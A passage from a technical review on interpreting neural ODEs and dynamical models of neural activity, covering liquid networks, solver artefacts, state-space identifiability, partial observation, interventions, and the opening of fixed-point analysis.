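Suppose τ is one second and A is 1. Without synaptic input, f is 0 and the neuron decays to 0 with a time constant of one second. If a strong input raises f to 9, the time constant drops to 0.1 seconds and the resting value rises to 0.9. The time constant is called "liquid" because it changes with the input. Since f sets both the speed and the resting value, such a neuron cannot respond quickly and also settle near zero unless A is close to zero.

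Hasani and colleagues prove that the effective time constant always lies between τ/(1 + τ·W) and τ, where W is a bound that depends on the neuron's incoming connections. They also prove that the state always stays between 0 and A, even if the input grows without limit. The state stays in this range because the synaptic term pulls it towards A at x = 0, while at x = A only the leak acts, pulling it back towards 0. Both results require f to be positive.

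A user can plot each neuron's effective time constant at every moment, but it equals the neuron's actual decay time only if f does not depend on the neuron's own state. Suppose τ = 1 second, A = 1 and a neuron excites itself, so that at x = 0.5 the function f equals 1 and increases with x at a rate of 4. This state is a fixed point with an effective time constant of half a second. The linearised rate of return is −1 − 1 + 4·0.5 = 0, so a small displacement neither shrinks nor grows at first, and the neuron stays near the fixed point for far longer than half a second. Loops through other neurons can have the same effect. The memory of a connected network depends on the eigenvalues of the whole system, as it did for the two leaky units that each kept 0.7 of their own value.

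Liquid networks are also slow to simulate. Their equations are stiff, meaning that some parts change much faster than others and standard solvers need very many steps. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, therefore looked for a formula that gives the state at any time directly. For a single neuron without a connection to itself they propose

x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A)·exp(−(w + f(I))·t)·f(−I) + A

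where w plays the role of 1/τ and I is the input. They prove that the error is at most |x(0) − A|·exp(−w·t), for an equation that they altered slightly to simplify the solution. This bound is tight at late times but weak at early ones. At t = 0 the formula does not even return the initial state: if f(−I) is 0.5, it starts halfway between x(0) and A. In practice the approximation can still be good. When Hasani and colleagues put the weights of a trained driving controller into the formula, its output followed that of the original equations with a mean squared error of 0.006.

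The model that Hasani and colleagues finally recommend moves further from the differential equation. To make training easier, they replace the exponential with a smoother sigmoid curve and the constants with neural networks. The sigmoid acts as a gate that blends the outputs of two networks according to the elapsed time. In predicting the motion of a simulated walking robot, this model had an error of 0.643, against 0.662 for the liquid network, and a pass through the training data took 0.08 minutes instead of 0.78. But the model is no longer a solution of the liquid equation and does not keep its time constants. In general it also cannot run backwards in time as a differential equation can, and they speculate that causes may be easier to infer from the version based on differential equations.

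### The 19-neuron driving controller

The best-known application is the lane-keeping controller in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), which steers a car with 19 liquid neurons and 253 synapses. Their sparse layout is inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. A convolutional network first turns the camera image into 32 features. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* reports that both parts were trained together on many hours of video of people driving around Boston.

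The developers have claimed interpretability since at least 2018, when *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, 2018) reported interpretable dynamics at the level of single cells. Ramin Hasani made a stronger claim in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), saying that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified and that this is impossible for larger deep learning models.

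The control part is small enough to inspect. Lechner and colleagues plot the activity and time constant of every neuron during driving, and the plots show which neurons are active in sharp left turns. But the 32 input features come from a network that the differential equations do not describe, and a neuron's response to a feature explains a steering decision only if we also know what in the image produces that feature. Hasani's statement that the system attends to the kerb and the horizon is based on maps of the image regions that influence it most. These maps are post-hoc explanations and do not depend on the liquid equation. The neuron plots also compare 13 cells of the controller with 64 cells of an LSTM, so part of the contrast comes from the difference in cell count.

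Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), again including Hasani, made a fairer comparison in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* by using similar numbers of cells in every network. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from physical quantities such as the angle of a joint. Each path through the tree is a rule that describes a situation. They then measured how many rules each neuron needed and how clearly each rule belonged to a single neuron.

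On a simulated running robot, the sparse liquid design needed 3.9 rules per neuron, compared with 5.6 for the LSTM, 5.8 for the GRU, 5.9 for the closed-form network and 6.0 for a recurrent network with a neural ODE. The sparse design also had the clearest assignment of rules to neurons in all three tasks, although the GRU needed slightly fewer rules on image-based driving. The two densely connected continuous-time models did about as well as the LSTM and the GRU, so continuous time alone brought no visible advantage. The gain more likely came from the sparse wiring, but the comparison did not include a densely wired liquid network, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the wiring from that of the liquid neurons. Wang and colleagues also analysed only one layer of the sparse design, the command neurons, but the whole recurrent state of the other recurrent networks.

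The decision trees are themselves post-hoc explanations. They give readable results for every architecture. Wang and colleagues found that neurons in other networks also specialise in particular regions of the pendulum's state space. In the running robot's controller, one neuron followed the phases of the gait and another was most active when the robot was about to trip. These are correlations, and showing that the second neuron helps the robot recover would require silencing it and seeing whether the robot falls more often.

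The form of an equation also does not guarantee that its terms correspond to causes in the world. *Interpretable recurrent neural networks in continuous-time control environments* (Hasani, 2020) describes liquid networks as dynamic causal models that learn causal relationships directly from training data. Their equation resembles the dynamic causal models that neuroscientists fit to brain scans. But if human drivers always brake when the car in front brakes, a network can learn to respond to that car's brake lights or to its growing size in the image. If the two always occur together in the recordings, it is impossible to tell from them which one the drivers were responding to.

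### From a vector field to a written formula

A neural vector field with more than three dimensions is hard to draw, so researchers also try to replace it with a formula. The standard method is SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, y, x², x·y and sin x. Regression then fits each variable's rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms. The method deletes the terms with small weights, refits the rest, and repeats until the list stops changing.

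Take a pendulum with friction, whose angle is θ and whose angular velocity is ω. If the library contains sin θ and the data are good, the method should return something close to

dω/dt = −1.00·sin θ − 0.20·ω

from which a person can read off gravity and friction. Applied to raw measurements, the method has to estimate rates of change from noisy data, which amplifies the noise. A trained neural ODE avoids this problem because its vector field gives a rate of change at any state. One evaluates the network at many states and runs the regression on the results.

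The formula can fail because the library lacks the right term. Without sin θ, the regression has to use polynomials such as θ − θ³/6. This approximation is nearly perfect for swings of up to 60 degrees, but it puts the pendulum's second fixed point, the upright position, at 140 degrees instead of 180. Data from small swings would not reveal the mistake. Libraries also grow quickly with the dimension of the state. A library with all products of up to three variables has 20 candidate terms for three dimensions, 286 for ten and 23,426 for fifty.

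There may also be no short formula for the dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that the dynamics of neural populations can or should be described by a few terms from a library. They add that spike counts are whole numbers, which do not suit a regression on rates of change, and that simple smoothing may remove the features of interest. A neural ODE that infers a smooth hidden state avoids the problem with spike counts, but its dynamics may still have no short formula. It also adds a difficulty, because an equation that is short in one set of hidden coordinates usually becomes long in another.

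Kolmogorov–Arnold neural ODEs, developed in 2024 and 2025, use a vector field designed to be readable. Each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies its own adjustable curve and the units only add, whereas an ordinary network multiplies by a weight at each connection and applies a fixed nonlinear function at each unit. After training, one can plot every curve, replace any that looks like a sine or a parabola with that function, and train the remaining constants again. The user does not have to choose a library of candidate functions in advance, but still needs one to name the curves. The approach works best for small networks, because a vector field with three variables and five hidden units already has 30 curves. Even the product xy is awkward, because a network that can only add curves has to build it from squares, for example as ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

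Either way, the formula only approximates the trained vector field. Simulating the formula and the network from the same starting states shows how closely they agree. Their agreement does not show whether the vector field itself is right, and the solver is one reason it may be wrong.

### When the solver becomes part of the model

Training does not adjust the flow of the vector field directly. It adjusts the output of the solver, and if the solver takes coarse steps, the weights can adapt to its errors. Consider a model that has learned the equation

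dx/dt = −16·x

with Euler steps of length 1/8. One step multiplies the state by 1 − 16/8 = −1, so a state of 1 becomes −1. Two half-steps multiply it by 0 twice and give 0. The true flow over the same time multiplies it by exp(−2), which is 0.135. After eight full steps the coarse solver has returned every state exactly to where it began, while the true flow has shrunk it to about a ten-millionth. A readout that separates final states above 0.5 from those below would work well with the coarse solver. With a more accurate one it would put almost every input in the same class.

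Here the vector field describes a rapid decay, but the trained model, which includes the solver, preserves information by flipping the state's sign at each step. A plot of the vector field alone would therefore misrepresent the computation. The mismatch is visible because the paths cross, which exact solutions cannot do. During one coarse step, the state at 1 moves in a straight line to −1 while the state at −1 moves to 1.

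Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found both effects in trained models. On a simulated classification task, a neural ODE trained with steps of 1/256 had smooth paths that did not cross, and its accuracy stayed the same when tested with finer steps. A model trained with steps of 1/8 had crossing paths, and its accuracy dropped sharply under a more exact solver. They repeated the test on four datasets: points on concentric spheres, a particle rolling into one of three valleys, MNIST's handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10's small photographs. They trained with Euler's method or a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, then varied the solver and step size.

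Each dataset had a critical step size above which accuracy depended on the solver used for testing. Below it, any solver at least as exact as the training solver gave about the same result. When training and testing used the same solver, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size, so the usual test score does not reveal the problem. The critical step size was larger for the Runge–Kutta method than for Euler's. Solvers that choose their own steps showed the same change in behaviour at a critical error tolerance. Chen and colleagues had used a strict tolerance of about 0.00000001 for their time-series models, which makes the problem much less likely there.

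Ott and colleagues turned this test into a method for choosing the step during training. After every 50 training iterations, the algorithm computes the accuracy on one batch of data twice, with the training solver and with a more exact one. If the exact solver does clearly worse, the algorithm shortens the step and lets the model recover. Otherwise it lengthens the step a little. This replaces a search over many fixed step sizes, at little cost in accuracy:

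| Dataset | Evaluations around the critical step | Best accuracy, fixed steps | Evaluations, adaptive step | Accuracy, adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 65–129 | 99.2% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| Three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |

The check compares only the predicted classes, so it can miss errors in the path that the readout ignores. Ott and colleagues train with Euler's method and check with the midpoint method, which takes half an Euler step and then uses the rate of change found there for the whole step. In the example of decay with rate 16, half an Euler step from a state of 1 leads to 0, where the rate of change is zero, so the midpoint method leaves the state at 1. Euler's method gives −1, and the true value is 0.135. If the readout depends only on the size of the state,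 ignoring its sign, both solvers produce the same class and the model passes. Checking with successively shorter Euler steps would reveal the problem, because halving the step once already gives 0.

Such a convergence test is standard in numerical analysis, and for models of physical systems it should compare predicted values instead of classes. Suppose a quantity decays according to dx/dt = −x and someone measures it every half second. Each measurement is then 0.607 times the one before. A model trained with one Euler step per measurement fits these data perfectly by learning the rate 0.787, because 1 − 0.5·0.787 = 0.607. The learned rate is 21% too low, even though no paths cross. Halving the step raises the predicted factor to 0.645, and with ever shorter steps it approaches 0.675. The predictions converge to this value instead of the measured 0.607, which shows that the learned rate was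 compensating for the solver's error. SINDy would turn this vector field into the wrong formula. Training with one fourth-order Runge–Kutta step per measurement would have recovered the rate to within 0.1%.

A model can depend on its solver's step size even when the solver is stable. For liquid networks, Hasani and colleagues designed a solver that treats the decay implicitly, so that the state can never overshoot and change sign. With a total decay rate of 16, a step of 1/8 and no driving term f·A, one step multiplies the state by 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. Two half-steps multiply it by 0.25, still well above the exact value of 0.135. The trained network works well at the step size used in training, but its time constants can be reliably interpreted in seconds only if its outputs stay the same when the steps get shorter.

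### Missing attractors

A model can pass every solver test and still have the wrong dynamics. Ott and colleagues designed the three-valley task so that a differential equation generates the data. A particle loses energy through friction and comes to rest at the bottom of one of the valleys, and the model must predict which one from the particle's starting position and velocity. The true vector field therefore has three attracting points, and they could compare it with the learned field.

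The learned vector field had no attracting points and only pushed the states of the three classes towards different regions, where the final layer could tell them apart. This is enough because the error depends only on where the states are at the final time, not on whether they would stay there. Many vector fields separate the classes equally well, and nothing in the training favours the true one. An analyst who took the learned vector field as a description of the particle would conclude that the particle never comes to rest.

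Versteeg and colleagues had much more success with fixed points, largely because they trained on different data. Their models had to reproduce whole trajectories, which constrains the vector field everywhere the trajectories go, whereas a class label constrains only the end of each path. Even their models failed where no trajectory went. A simple check for a neural ODE trained on labels is to run the solver past the final time used in training. If the states drift on through the regions where the classifier read them, the model has sorted its inputs without representing the valleys.

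## What an observation equation settles and what it leaves open

A neural ODE follows a fixed path from its initial state, so any deviation of the data from that path counts as measurement error. In a statistical state-space model, noise in the state equation disturbs the system itself and carries into later states, while noise in the observation equation affects only a single measurement. Separating these two kinds of noise is the clearest benefit of an observation equation, and it can change an analyst's conclusions considerably.

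### Process noise and measurement noise

Take the memory that keeps nine tenths of its value, disturb it at every step and measure it with some error:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + ε(t)

y(t) = x(t) + η(t)

Suppose the state noise ε has variance 0.19 and the measurement noise η has variance 1. The variance of the hidden state settles at 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1, so the measurements have variance 2. An analyst without an observation equation would predict each measurement from the one before it. The best multiplier for this prediction is the covariance of neighbouring measurements divided by their variance, 0.9/2 = 0.45. This multiplier implies a time constant of 1.25 steps, but the hidden state's true time constant is 9.5 steps.

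The measurements contain enough information to correct the mistake. Errors at different times are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between measurements at different times. That covariance is 0.9 for measurements one step apart and 0.81 for measurements two steps apart. Dividing 0.81 by 0.9 gives the correct factor, 0.9. Fitting a state-space model uses the whole pattern of covariances in this way.

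Durstewitz (2016), in *A State Space Approach for Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the PLRNN both kinds of noise:

x(t) = A·x(t−1) + W·max(0, x(t−1) − θ) + s(t) + ε(t)

y(t) = C·max(0, x(t) − θ) + η(t)

Here θ contains a threshold for each unit, s(t) is a known input and y(t) is the recorded activity. Only activity above the threshold affects the measurements, much as an electrode outside a neuron detects its spikes but not the voltage that builds up to them. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the states and estimating the parameters. Estimating the states alone is hard because, with five units and 800 time steps, there are 2^4000 ways for units to be above or below threshold. The algorithm guesses one of these combinations, solves the resulting linear equations and corrects any guesses that don't match the solution. It may end in a poor solution, so Durstewitz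 ran it from many starting points.

Durstewitz applied the model, with five hidden states, to recordings of 19 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rats, which had to alternate between two levers and remember their previous choice for at least ten seconds. For some neurons the model predicted even large differences between trials, while for others it captured only the average trend. Two of the hidden states differed between left and right trials throughout the delay, in effect carrying the memory. Two more responded to the left and right cues, but that was partly built in, because he fed each cue into one of them.

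To see how the model held the memory, he refitted it from 200 starting points. Only 2% of the fitted models had several stable states. The largest eigenvalues at the fixed points tended to be close to 1, so the memory mostly decayed slowly instead of being held in its own attractor. The delay lasts at least 20 of the model's half-second steps. Over 20 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step leaves 12% of a value, while a factor of 0.99 leaves 82%.

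Georgia Koppe and colleagues extended the model to brain imaging in 2019. Functional MRI measures blood oxygenation, which changes several seconds after the neural activity that drives it. Their observation equation therefore smooths the hidden states over time with a standard response curve before mapping them to brain regions, and a separate term accounts for disturbances such as head movement. Without the smoothing, the state equation would have to reproduce the delay, and an analyst could mistake the slow blood response for slow neural activity.

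### One system in two sets of coordinates

An observation equation with adjustable weights does not determine what the individual hidden states are. Take a linear model:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + ε(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + η(t)

Choose any invertible matrix T and define new states z = T·x. Multiplying the state equation by T and replacing x with T⁻¹·z gives

z(t+1) = (T·A·T⁻¹)·z(t) + T·B·u(t) + T·ε(t)

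y(t) = (C·T⁻¹)·z(t) + η(t)

This is another state-space model, with different matrices and the same outputs. Since T was arbitrary, there are infinitely many such models, and no amount of input and output data can distinguish among them.

Suppose A is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and the readout C is (1, 1). The model then consists of two separate memories, one slow and one fast, and the output is their sum. Now let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The equations become

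z₁(t+1) = 0.7·z₁(t) + 0.2·z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.2·z₁(t) + 0.7·z₂(t)

y(t) = z₁(t)

These are the two coupled units from the background section, with a readout of (1, 0). If both memories start at 1, the two descriptions run as follows:

| Step | Separate memories x₁, x₂ | Output x₁ + x₂ | Coupled units z₁, z₂ | Output z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4, 0.4 | 1.4 |
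| 2 | 0.81, 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.06, 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.729, 0.125 | 0.854 | 0.854, 0.604 | 0.854 |

In one description of this system, the two parts don't interact, and the output falls quickly at first because a fast memory fades. In the other description the parts do interact, and the same initial fall happens because the second unit starts empty and has little to feed back.

Assumptions about the noise do not distinguish the separate memories from the coupled units either. If the separate memories receive independent noise of equal variance, the coupled units do too, with twice the variance. More generally, one can rescale the states until their noise has equal variance in every direction, and any rotation will then keep it equal.

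Several properties are the same in every description. The matrices A and T·A·T⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, here 0.9 and 0.5. The effect of an input on the output k steps after it enters the state is C·Aᵏ·B in both, because each T cancels with its inverse. With many outputs, the pattern of measurements that decays at each rate is also the same, so a neuroscientist can say which neurons take part in a slow decay. Durstewitz's finding of eigenvalues near 1 is therefore safer than the claim that the fourth and fifth hidden states carry the memory.

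The rectifier in a PLRNN limits how the units can be transformed, because it acts on each unit separately and a mixture of units generally no longer fits the form of the equation. Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number still work. Durstewitz concludes that the model is identifiable at most up to a linear transformation, which he considers acceptable for someone more interested in the dynamics than in exact parameters. He sets the process noise variance of every state to 0.01, which fixes the scale by convention. In a test on a known five-unit network, the best of 240 runs recovered states that correlated well with the true ones, although some had a different scale.

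### How a flexible readout widens the choice

A nonlinear readout allows nonlinear changes of coordinates. If z = h(x) for an invertible function h, the state equation f becomes h∘f∘h⁻¹ and the readout g becomes g∘h⁻¹, which means applying h⁻¹ and then g. The outputs again stay the same.

With a sufficiently flexible readout, even the eigenvalue can change. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) and the output equals x. If we define z = x³, then z(t+1) = 0.729·z(t), and the output is the cube root of z. The output shrinks by 10% per step in both descriptions, but the time constant of the hidden state is 9.5 steps for x and 3.2 for z. Requiring the change of variables and its inverse to be smooth rules out this example, because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. Under that requirement, the number of fixed points, the eigenvalues at them and the periods of cycles stay the same,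 but distances, speeds and the straightness of a line attractor can change. However, a neural network can approximate a cube root closely everywhere except very near zero, where noisy data would hardly show the difference.

Fixing the readout in advance removes much of this freedom. Lu, Ariño and Soljačić (2021), in *Discovering Sparse Interpretable Dynamics from Partial Observations*, assume that some variables of a system are visible and the rest hidden. An encoder reconstructs the hidden variables from the visible ones, and a sparse formula of the kind SINDy produces must reproduce the visible variables' rates of change. One of their tests is the Lorenz system, with u and v visible and w hidden:

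du/dt = p·(v − u)

dv/dt = u·(r − w) − v

dw/dt = u·v − b·w

Lu and colleagues report that the method identified the equations and reconstructed w with an error of 0.17% of its range. The variables u and v have a fixed meaning because they are measured. But the measurements don't determine the scale of w, because doubling w only halves the coefficient of u·w in the equation for v and doubles that of u·v in the equation for w.

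An offset is possible too. With W = r − w, the last two equations become

dv/dt = u·W − v

dW/dt = b·r − b·W − u·v

Both versions of the system have seven terms when multiplied out, so a search for the shortest formula cannot distinguish them if its library includes a constant. Sparsity does exclude more complicated mixtures, such as replacing w with w + u², which would usually add terms. The symbolic equations are therefore much better determined than the weights of a neural network, but determining the size of a hidden variable still requires measuring it or having prior knowledge. Like SINDy on raw measurements, the method is also sensitive to noise.

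### Hidden states that the system does not have

A model can also have too many states. Adding a third memory with a readout weight of zero to the two separate ones changes no output. In a nonlinear model, such a state can influence the others and improve the fit, even though nothing in the system corresponds to it.

Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, tried to prevent this by making the readout injective, so that any change in the hidden state changes the predicted activity. Their readout pads the hidden state with zeros until it has as many entries as there are neurons. A small network then adjusts it in 20 steps, and subtracting the adjustments in reverse order approximately recovers the state. An invented state therefore affects the predictions and makes them less accurate if the data do not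 support it.

They simulated 12 neurons driven by the three-variable Arneodo system, each with its own S-shaped response, and fitted neural ODEs with three kinds of readout. With three hidden dimensions, the true state linearly explained 93% of the variation in the hidden state for the injective readout, 89% for an ordinary neural network readout and 70% for a linear one. When they added dimensions, the ordinary network's score fell rapidly while the injective readout's stayed high. In a related experiment, about six of the ten dimensions in the largest models with linear readouts had no effect on the predicted rates. A different injective design gave similar results, which supports injectivity as the cause.

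On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, a ten-dimensional model with the injective readout predicted held-out neurons better than a 25-dimensional one with a linear readout (0.333 versus 0.287 bits per spike). This shows that the model is compact, but no true state was available for comparison. Injectivity also doesn't determine the coordinates, because combining an injective readout with any invertible change of coordinates gives another injective readout. Versteeg and colleagues call the search for a unique latent system futile.

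Tests with known answers need systems that compute something, because the brain, unlike the Arneodo system, receives inputs and pursues goals. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026), introduced a set of networks trained on five tasks, including remembering three bits and moving a simulated arm, along with simulated spikes from the networks' units. Researchers fit a model to the spikes and compare the model's hidden states with those of the trained network.

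Tests of 35 neural ODEs with 2 to 64 dimensions on the three-bit task confirmed that small models miss real features and large ones add spurious ones. Some of the spurious features can be detected without knowing the true states, by checking whether a model's hidden states can be reconstructed from its predicted firing rates. How well this reconstruction worked closely matched the results of comparing the models with the true states, although the check can miss a spurious state that changes the rates only very slightly.

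In another task, the model that fit best gave the most misleading explanation. The trained network stores which of two stimuli it received in the phase of an oscillation. As the fitted models grew, their R² for the firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, but the agreement of their hidden states with the true ones fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The hidden states separated the two stimuli in a way that wrongly suggested the network stored them as different levels of activity.

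Unknown inputs cause a different error. If a recorded quantity stays at 1, the state equation x(t+1) = x(t) explains this as memory, but x(t+1) = u(t), with an inferred input of 1 at every step, explains it equally well without any memory. In the three-bit task, some models that had to infer their inputs reproduced the hidden activity almost perfectly but had none of the relevant fixed points, because the inferred inputs produced that activity instead. Only models with accurate inputs had the right fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* has no measure of input accuracy that works without the true inputs, so this error is especially hard to detect in real recordings.

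### Accurate states with inaccurate rates of change

A model's hidden state can closely match the true one and still follow the wrong equation. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the classic equations for a nerve cell's voltage, in which three hidden variables, called gates, control the flow of sodium and potassium. They trained the models only on simulated currents and voltages. They then fitted a map from the hidden state and the voltage to the gates, and used the chain rule to express the learned dynamics in terms of the gates.

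The main model assumed voltage-dependent decay and a current law similar to the real one, but not the identity or number of the gates. Under voltage clamp, where the experimenter imposes the voltage and measures the current, the map recovered the fast sodium gate m with an R² above 0.99. At the same points, the R² for the gate's rate of change was between 0.11 and 0.30, depending on the number of hidden states. The procedure itself works, since it gave an R² of 0.97 or more on known transformations of the true equations.

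The speed of the gate is part of the reason. Since m follows the voltage quickly, the imposed voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976, so we learn little about the hidden state from a high score. Speed also magnifies errors, because the equation for each gate contains the term −m/τ, and an error e in the gate therefore shifts its rate of change by −e/τ. An error of 0.01 shifts the rate by 0.05 per millisecond if τ is 0.2 milliseconds, but only by 0.002 if τ is 5 milliseconds. The fitted map adds its own error, which can cancel this one or make it worse.

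Training the model as a differential equation did not close the gap between recovering m and recovering its rate of change. A latent ODE recovered m with an R² of 0.983 but its rate of change with an R² of only 0.068. A deep state-space model did better, with R² values of 0.993 and 0.406, but its rates of change were still far from correct. Zang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and maps they tested. Within those limits, the result is a strong reason not to treat successful decoding of a known quantity as proof that a model has found the law behind it.

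### A memory inferred from missing neurons

Eigenvalues survive a change of coordinates, but they can still be wrong if the recording omits part of the system. Imagine two units with a time constant of 1. The first receives only noise, and the second receives noise plus four times the first:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 4·x₁ + noise

Neither unit excites itself, so no memory in this system has a time constant above 1. Let the noise be strong enough to give a single isolated unit a variance of 1. The second unit then has a variance of 9, because it also passes on the fluctuations of the first. Now suppose an experimenter records only the second unit and fits it with one self-exciting unit, assuming the same noise:

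dx/dt = −x + a·x + noise

This unit has a variance of 1/(1 − a), so it matches the recording if a is 8/9, which gives it a time constant of 9. The fitted model has a long memory because nothing else in it can produce the large fluctuations. A model with a second, unrecorded unit could represent the true system, but the experimenter would have to know that the second unit was needed.

The example follows a formula for long recordings with no penalty on large weights, from *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* by Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024). They also tested two larger circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, whose connection matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1. The other was a chain, which keeps a signal by passing it from one pattern of activity to the next, and whose eigenvalues are all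 0. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each and fitted a linear state-space model with five hidden states.

The model reproduced the recordings from both circuits very well, but it represented both as line attractors. In each case, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest, and other researchers had already taken a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor. With fixed time constants and only a few hidden states, the model cannot build a long chain, so it can hold a value for long only by using a large eigenvalue. The observation equation did not help because it describes how the recorded neurons depend on the chosen hidden states, not how many states are missing.

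Missing neurons do not always have this effect. When the connections were symmetric, Qian and colleagues recovered line attractors correctly and found no false ones. But in nonlinear networks with simple, low-rank connections, partial recording could produce additional stable fixed points and cycles. The eigenvalues near 1 in Durstewitz's rats came from 19 neurons, so the recordings alone cannot rule out a chain of activity as the source of the slow memory. Larger recordings should reduce the problem. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can vary widely around the true dynamics, even when the form of the equations is known.

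### Known wiring and interventions

Anatomical knowledge can exclude many of the false mechanisms. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections between the two populations and relied on false recurrent connections within the target population. A model given a map of which connections exist, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of their signs and sizes. It also relaxed from an artificially saturated state much as the true circuit did, whereas the unconstrained model oscillated.

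When the wiring is unknown, stimulation can provide the missing information. In the example with two memories, both descriptions predict the same recordings if the system is undisturbed, but they differ in what a pulse aimed at a single variable can do. Suppose a pulse overwrites x₂. In the coupled description, the same pulse would have to erase the difference between z₁ and z₂ without changing their sum, which overwriting either variable alone cannot do.

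Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their state equation is

x(t+1) = m(t)⊙g(x(t)) + B·u(t) + ε(t)

where u is the stimulation, B maps it to the hidden variables, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m(t) is 0 for every variable that the stimulation targets and 1 for the others. A targeted variable therefore loses all dependence on the past, which makes the intervention "hard". The model learns B from the data, so the experimenter does not need to know in advance which variables a stimulation site affects.

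Their first result needs no stimulation. It assumes that the readout is injective and smooth with a smooth inverse, that the process noise is Gaussian with the same covariance everywhere, and that g is smooth and locally invertible near at least one state. The measurement noise must also be of a known type from which one can recover the distribution of the noiseless signal. Any two such models that produce the same data then have hidden states related by

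x̂ = M·x + c

with an invertible matrix M and a constant c. Bent coordinates drop out because they would distort the noise. In the cube example, a disturbance of fixed size in x becomes a larger disturbance in x³ when x is large, so the noise could not have the same variance everywhere. Rotations and other linear mixtures remain possible, as in the case of the separate and coupled memories.

Hard interventions remove the mixtures. Comparing the two models with and without a given stimulation gives the condition M·D = D̂·M, where the diagonal matrices D and D̂ contain the two models' masks for that stimulation. An entry of M must therefore be zero if it links a variable the stimulation targets in one model to a variable it does not target in the other. If every pair of hidden variables has some stimulation that targets exactly one of the two, then each estimated variable corresponds to a single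 true one. The theorem also requires that the states can take any value, both with and without stimulation.

The method thus identifies the hidden variables up to their order, scale, sign and offset, together with the state equation and readout in those coordinates. Under these conditions, whether two hidden variables interact has a definite answer. The original version (Nejatbakhsh and Wang, 2025) gave the same guarantee only for linear state equations and piecewise-linear readouts. Neither version identifies the connections between individual neurons, and both assume that the model class contains the true system.

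The theorem concerns unlimited data, so Tolle and colleagues also tested how much stimulation a model needs. They simulated three explanations of decision-making that can produce similar-looking recordings: a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable states. A nonlinear model trained with stimulation recovered all three flow fields, while a linear one merged the two stable states into one. For the two-state system, accuracy rose from near chance without stimulation to near perfect with about 600 pulses. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. The model could reconstruct the recordings almost perfectly even when its hidden states were wrong, but how accurately it predicted a whole trajectory from the initial state was a good indicator of whether they were right.

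Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of a macaque, with 96 electrodes and 12 stimulation sites, gave a more limited test. The nonlinear model predicted responses to stimulation better than the linear one, which suggests the brain's dynamics are nonlinear but does not show the hidden variables are correct. For a patient with epilepsy, Tolle and colleagues left one stimulation site out of the training data. At that site, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and the theorem does not cover new sites.

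A real electrical pulse may also add to ongoing activity without erasing the past. The method still worked in simulations with somewhat softer interventions, but it is not guaranteed to work for them. Silencing neurons with light probably comes closer to a hard intervention. An experimenter trying to distinguish two separate memories from two coupled ones would therefore do better to silence or overwrite each candidate variable than to record the undisturbed system for longer.

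## Reading a network through fixed points and linearisation

A researcher can inspect every weight in a trained network and start it in any state, but with hundreds of units it is hard to know which states to examine. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the states where the network's activity almost stops changing and describing its behaviour near each one with a linear model. The method leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy. However, it can only explain the part of the computation that depends on behaviour near those states.

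### Searching for states that barely change

A single unit can store one bit:

x(t+1) = tanh(2·x(t))

This update has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. It doubles small deviations from 0, so the state moves away, and multiplies small deviations from the outer points by 0.17, so the state returns. The outer points hold the two values of the bit, and the middle point is the boundary between them. One can calculate such points exactly for networks built from linear pieces, but for most others one has to search numerically.

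Sussillo and Barak write the network as dx/dt = F(x) and define

q(x) = ½·|F(x)|²

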